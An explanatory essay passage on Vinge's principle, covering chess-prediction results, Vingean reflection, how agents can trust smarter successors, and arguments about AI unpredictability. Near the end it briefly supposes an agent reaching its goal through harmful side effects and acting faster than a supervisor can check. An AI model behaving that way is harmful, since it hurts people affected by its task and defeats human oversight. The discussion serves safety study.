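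Measured rates are much lower. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) compared how often several programs predicted human players' moves in online games. Maia 1100 and Maia 1900 are models trained on the games of players rated about 1100 and 1900. Maia-2 is a single model trained on the games of players at all levels, and it takes both players' ratings into account. Stockfish is a conventional chess program that looks for the best move.

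| Predictor | Skilled players | Advanced players | Master players |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maia 1100 | 51% | 49% | 46% |
| Maia 1900 | 49% | 52% | 53% |
| Maia-2 | 52% | 54% | 54% |
| Stockfish, deepest search tested | 37% | 40% | 45% |

The first row comes closest to showing a weaker player predicting stronger ones. The model of 1100-rated players predicts moves less accurately as the players get better, as we would expect from Vinge's principle, but it still predicts nearly half of the strongest group's moves. A random guess among 20 legal moves would be right 5% of the time. The figure is only a rough guide to what a weak player could do, because the model was trained to imitate weak players rather than predict strong ones. It may also play better than the people it learned from, because choosing their most common move avoids many of their individual blunders.

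Stockfish has the opposite problem, as it predicts strong players better than weak ones. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, found this in all 15 versions they tested, which searched to different depths, on about 500,000 positions for each of nine levels of human skill. Weakening the program didn't help it predict weak players, as the strongest versions were the best predictors at almost every level. In later tests by Tang and colleagues, Stockfish still mispredicted most moves by players in every group. An agent can therefore be unpredictable because it makes unusual mistakes, so our failure to predict it doesn't show that it is smarter than we are.

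### Predicting the result without the moves

The Elo formula uses only the two players' ratings, so someone who has never played chess can use it to forecast a score. A player rated 800 points above an opponent has an expected score of 0.99. In his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines a weak player watching Kasparov play an ordinary grandmaster. The weak player can only predict the move that looks best to him, so in any given position he would predict the same move for either player. But because he believes Kasparov is the better player, he expects Kasparov to win.

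Yudkowsky's other example is a friend who drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict whether she will turn left or right at any junction, but you can be confident that you will arrive. You need to believe that she wants you to catch your flight, can plan a route and knows the city, but you don't need to know where the journey starts.

The result is easier to predict than the turns because the driver chooses each turn to bring about the result. If a road is closed, she takes another route to the same destination. One reader of the essay compares this to a thermostat set to 20°C. We can predict the room's temperature next week without knowing when the heating will be on, which depends on the weather and how many people are in the room.

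Another reader objects that a pinball also follows an unpredictable path to a predictable end. But a pinball reaches the hole because nearly every path leads there, and we could calculate where it would end up from the chance of it bouncing left or right at each bumper. A similar calculation from the weak player's probabilities for Kasparov's individual moves would not predict his win.

Results are sometimes no easier to predict than acts. If two brilliant chess players have equal ratings, each has an expected score of 0.5, and we are as unsure who will win as we would be with two equally rated beginners. A brilliant player may also lose because they started from a lost position. Even when we expect Kasparov to win, we can predict only that broad result, not where his pieces will be at the end.

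### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Suppose that for every position you write down how likely you think Deep Blue is to make each legal move. These probabilities can be calibrated but of little use, as when you give each of 20 legal moves 5%. Arbital describes an imaginary player, RandomBlue, that picks its moves at random with exactly your probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but you should expect Deep Blue to win more often. An unexpected move should also raise your estimate of Deep Blue's chances of winning and lower your estimate of RandomBlue's.

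Suppose the player can make a safe move, which gives it a 70% chance of winning, or sacrifice its queen. You think there is a 10% chance that the sacrifice works. If it works, the player will win 95% of the time, and if it doesn't, 10%. Deep Blue will calculate whether the sacrifice works and make it only if it does, so you think there is a 10% chance that Deep Blue will make it. RandomBlue makes the sacrifice 10% of the time whether or not it works. To isolate the effect of this one move, suppose Deep Blue plays the rest of the game in both cases.

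When RandomBlue makes the sacrifice, its chance of winning is 18.5% (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.1), compared with 95% when Deep Blue makes it.

| Player | Before the move | After the safe move | After the sacrifice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep Blue | 72.5% | 70% | 95% |
| RandomBlue | 65% | 70% | 18.5% |

If Deep Blue makes a move that you thought unlikely, it must have rated that move above the one you thought best. Usually this means it has found something good that you missed. If RandomBlue makes the same move, it chose the move by a random draw, so you have no reason to think better of the move than before.

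You and Deep Blue can both see the whole board, and the rules of chess determine whether the sacrifice works. A logically omniscient onlooker would already know whether it does. She would also give Deep Blue's move a probability of 1, so a RandomBlue that drew its moves from her probabilities would always make the same move as Deep Blue. The two players differ for you only because Deep Blue has done a calculation that you haven't, so you can learn the answer from its move.

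In games with hidden information, empirical uncertainty can have the same effect. A surprising raise from a good poker player suggests that she has good cards. A commenter on *Expected Creative Surprises*, Yudkowsky's earlier essay about a similar random player, suggests treating the chess case as one of asymmetric information, where one side knows more than the other. This works if we count the results of calculations as information.

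A surprising move should raise your estimate of a player's chances only if you have strong grounds to trust the player. Suppose a third player always makes the sacrifice when it works, but also makes it in 10% of the cases where it doesn't. Cases where it doesn't work are nine times as common as cases where it does, so almost half of this player's sacrifices will fail. This small error rate is enough that seeing a sacrifice should lower your estimate of the player's chances from 67% to 55%.

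The timetable agent could face the same question about itself. Suppose that at the agent's step 10, a copy on a faster machine reports that by its own step 300,000 it had discarded half its timetable and started on the art lessons, which the agent considers the easiest. If the agent's record shows that its late changes of plan nearly always help, it should raise its credence that it will finish. If they often fail, it should lower it.

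### Trusting a later self that knows more

Deep Blue's programmers decided to run the program without knowing what moves it would make. They had studied how it searched, so they had good reason to believe it would look for winning moves and be good at finding them. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* defines the term as reasoning about a mind whose exact outputs one can't predict, including one's own later mind. A chess player reasons this way when she decides to think for another minute. She can't know what she will think, but she continues because she expects to spend the minute looking for a way to win.

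The timetable agent can have similar grounds for confidence that it will finish. It needs reason to believe that its later self will still be looking for a clash-free timetable and will be able to find one. Suppose it is 98% sure that its later self will still be trying, and that in the past it has finished the timetable for 85% of comparable schools when it kept trying. Its credence that it will finish should then be about 0.98 × 0.85, or 83%, even though it doesn't know which arrangement it will find.

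A later self with the same code will probably have the same goals. An agent that builds a different program also has to give it the right goals, a problem that *Embedded Agency* calls value loading.

Researchers who study self-modifying agents require that an agent refer to its successor's acts only "inside quantifiers", which are expressions such as "for every". The agent should not need to know that the successor will hand in timetable number 4,812. It should reason in general terms:

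for every timetable x, if the successor hands in x, then x has no clashes.

The agent can prove that any timetable its successor hands in will have no clashes if the successor's code counts the clashes in each timetable and hands one in only when the count is zero. The agent doesn't need to understand how the successor searches for timetables. The proof would also hold for a successor that never handed anything in, so the agent needs a separate reason to expect a timetable by the deadline, such as a known limit on how long the search can run.

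This check is easy to trust because it is simple. If the successor instead acted on whatever it could prove to be good, the agent would have to trust the successor's proofs and would meet the Löbian obstacle. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) argues that guarantees about self-modifying programs can't hold in general when computation is unbounded, but that designers can recover them by bounding it.

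An agent can also undervalue a smarter successor if it multiplies the probability of each act by its own estimate of how good that act is and adds up the results. For the chess position above, this gives 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.185, or 65%, which is the value of RandomBlue. The right figure for Deep Blue is 72.5%, because it makes the sacrifice only when the sacrifice works. The agent's calculation gives no value to what the successor will find out.

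The error is easy to correct here because the example specifies exactly how Deep Blue's choice depends on what it finds. There is no general method for correcting such errors. Fallenstein and Soares say in the summary of their 2015 MIRI paper that the usual framework of maximising expected utility fails to represent abstract reasoning about smarter successors. *Embedded Agency* attributes this failure to the framework's assumption of logical omniscience, under which believing that one's later self will act rationally is the same as knowing which plan it will follow. The formal results so far cover only limited kinds of agent, such as those that accept any act whose expected result exceeds a threshold.

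### Stronger claims

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) argues that people can't "precisely and consistently" predict what a smarter-than-human system will do, even if they know its final goals. The proof applies the chess argument to all decisions. If a person could accurately predict the system's decisions, she could make the same decisions herself. She would then be as smart as the system, which contradicts the assumption that it is smarter than any person. The proof has the same limits as the chess argument, and Yampolskiy accepts one of them when he says predictions can still be better than random. The subtitle of the journal version limits the claim to "accurately predicting all actions".

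He also concludes that people can make AI safer but never completely safe, because it is unpredictable. This doesn't follow from his proof. The successor that checks its timetables will never hand in one with clashes, and we can know this without predicting any timetable. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) points out that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and knock the board over. The novice can be confident of this because the program can affect so little outside the game. We would be less confident about an agent with internet access and a budget.

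Yampolskiy's better argument is that there are many ways to reach any goal, and most of them have bad side effects. A driver who always reaches the airport may run red lights to get there. A timetable with no clashes might give one teacher every early lesson of the week. A programmer can add rules to exclude such results, but only if she thinks of them first, and a smarter agent may use methods that would never have occurred to her. Confidence that an agent will reach its goal therefore doesn't justify confidence about what else it will do on the way.

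*Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* argues that an AI's actions become harder to predict as its intelligence increases, and eventually impossible. It adds that making an AI pursue the right ends requires predicting features of it such as its actions or goals. But an agent's goals may be predictable when its actions are not, as with the driver. The chess results only partly fit the first claim, since Stockfish and Maia-2 both predicted the Master group better than the Skilled group. How predictable an agent is depends on what the predictor knows as well as how intelligent the agent is.

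*The way AGI wins could look very stupid* objects to the common use of Vinge's principle to argue that a superhuman AI would act through technologies we can't foresee. It says that in domains where AI is already superhuman, people can usually understand what the AI does. However, people can often understand a move after seeing it even if they couldn't have predicted it, just as a school can take minutes to check a timetable that took hours to find. A supervisor who sees each act before it takes effect can therefore reject bad ones without predicting any of them. This protects her less if the harm appears only later, or if the agent acts faster than she can check.
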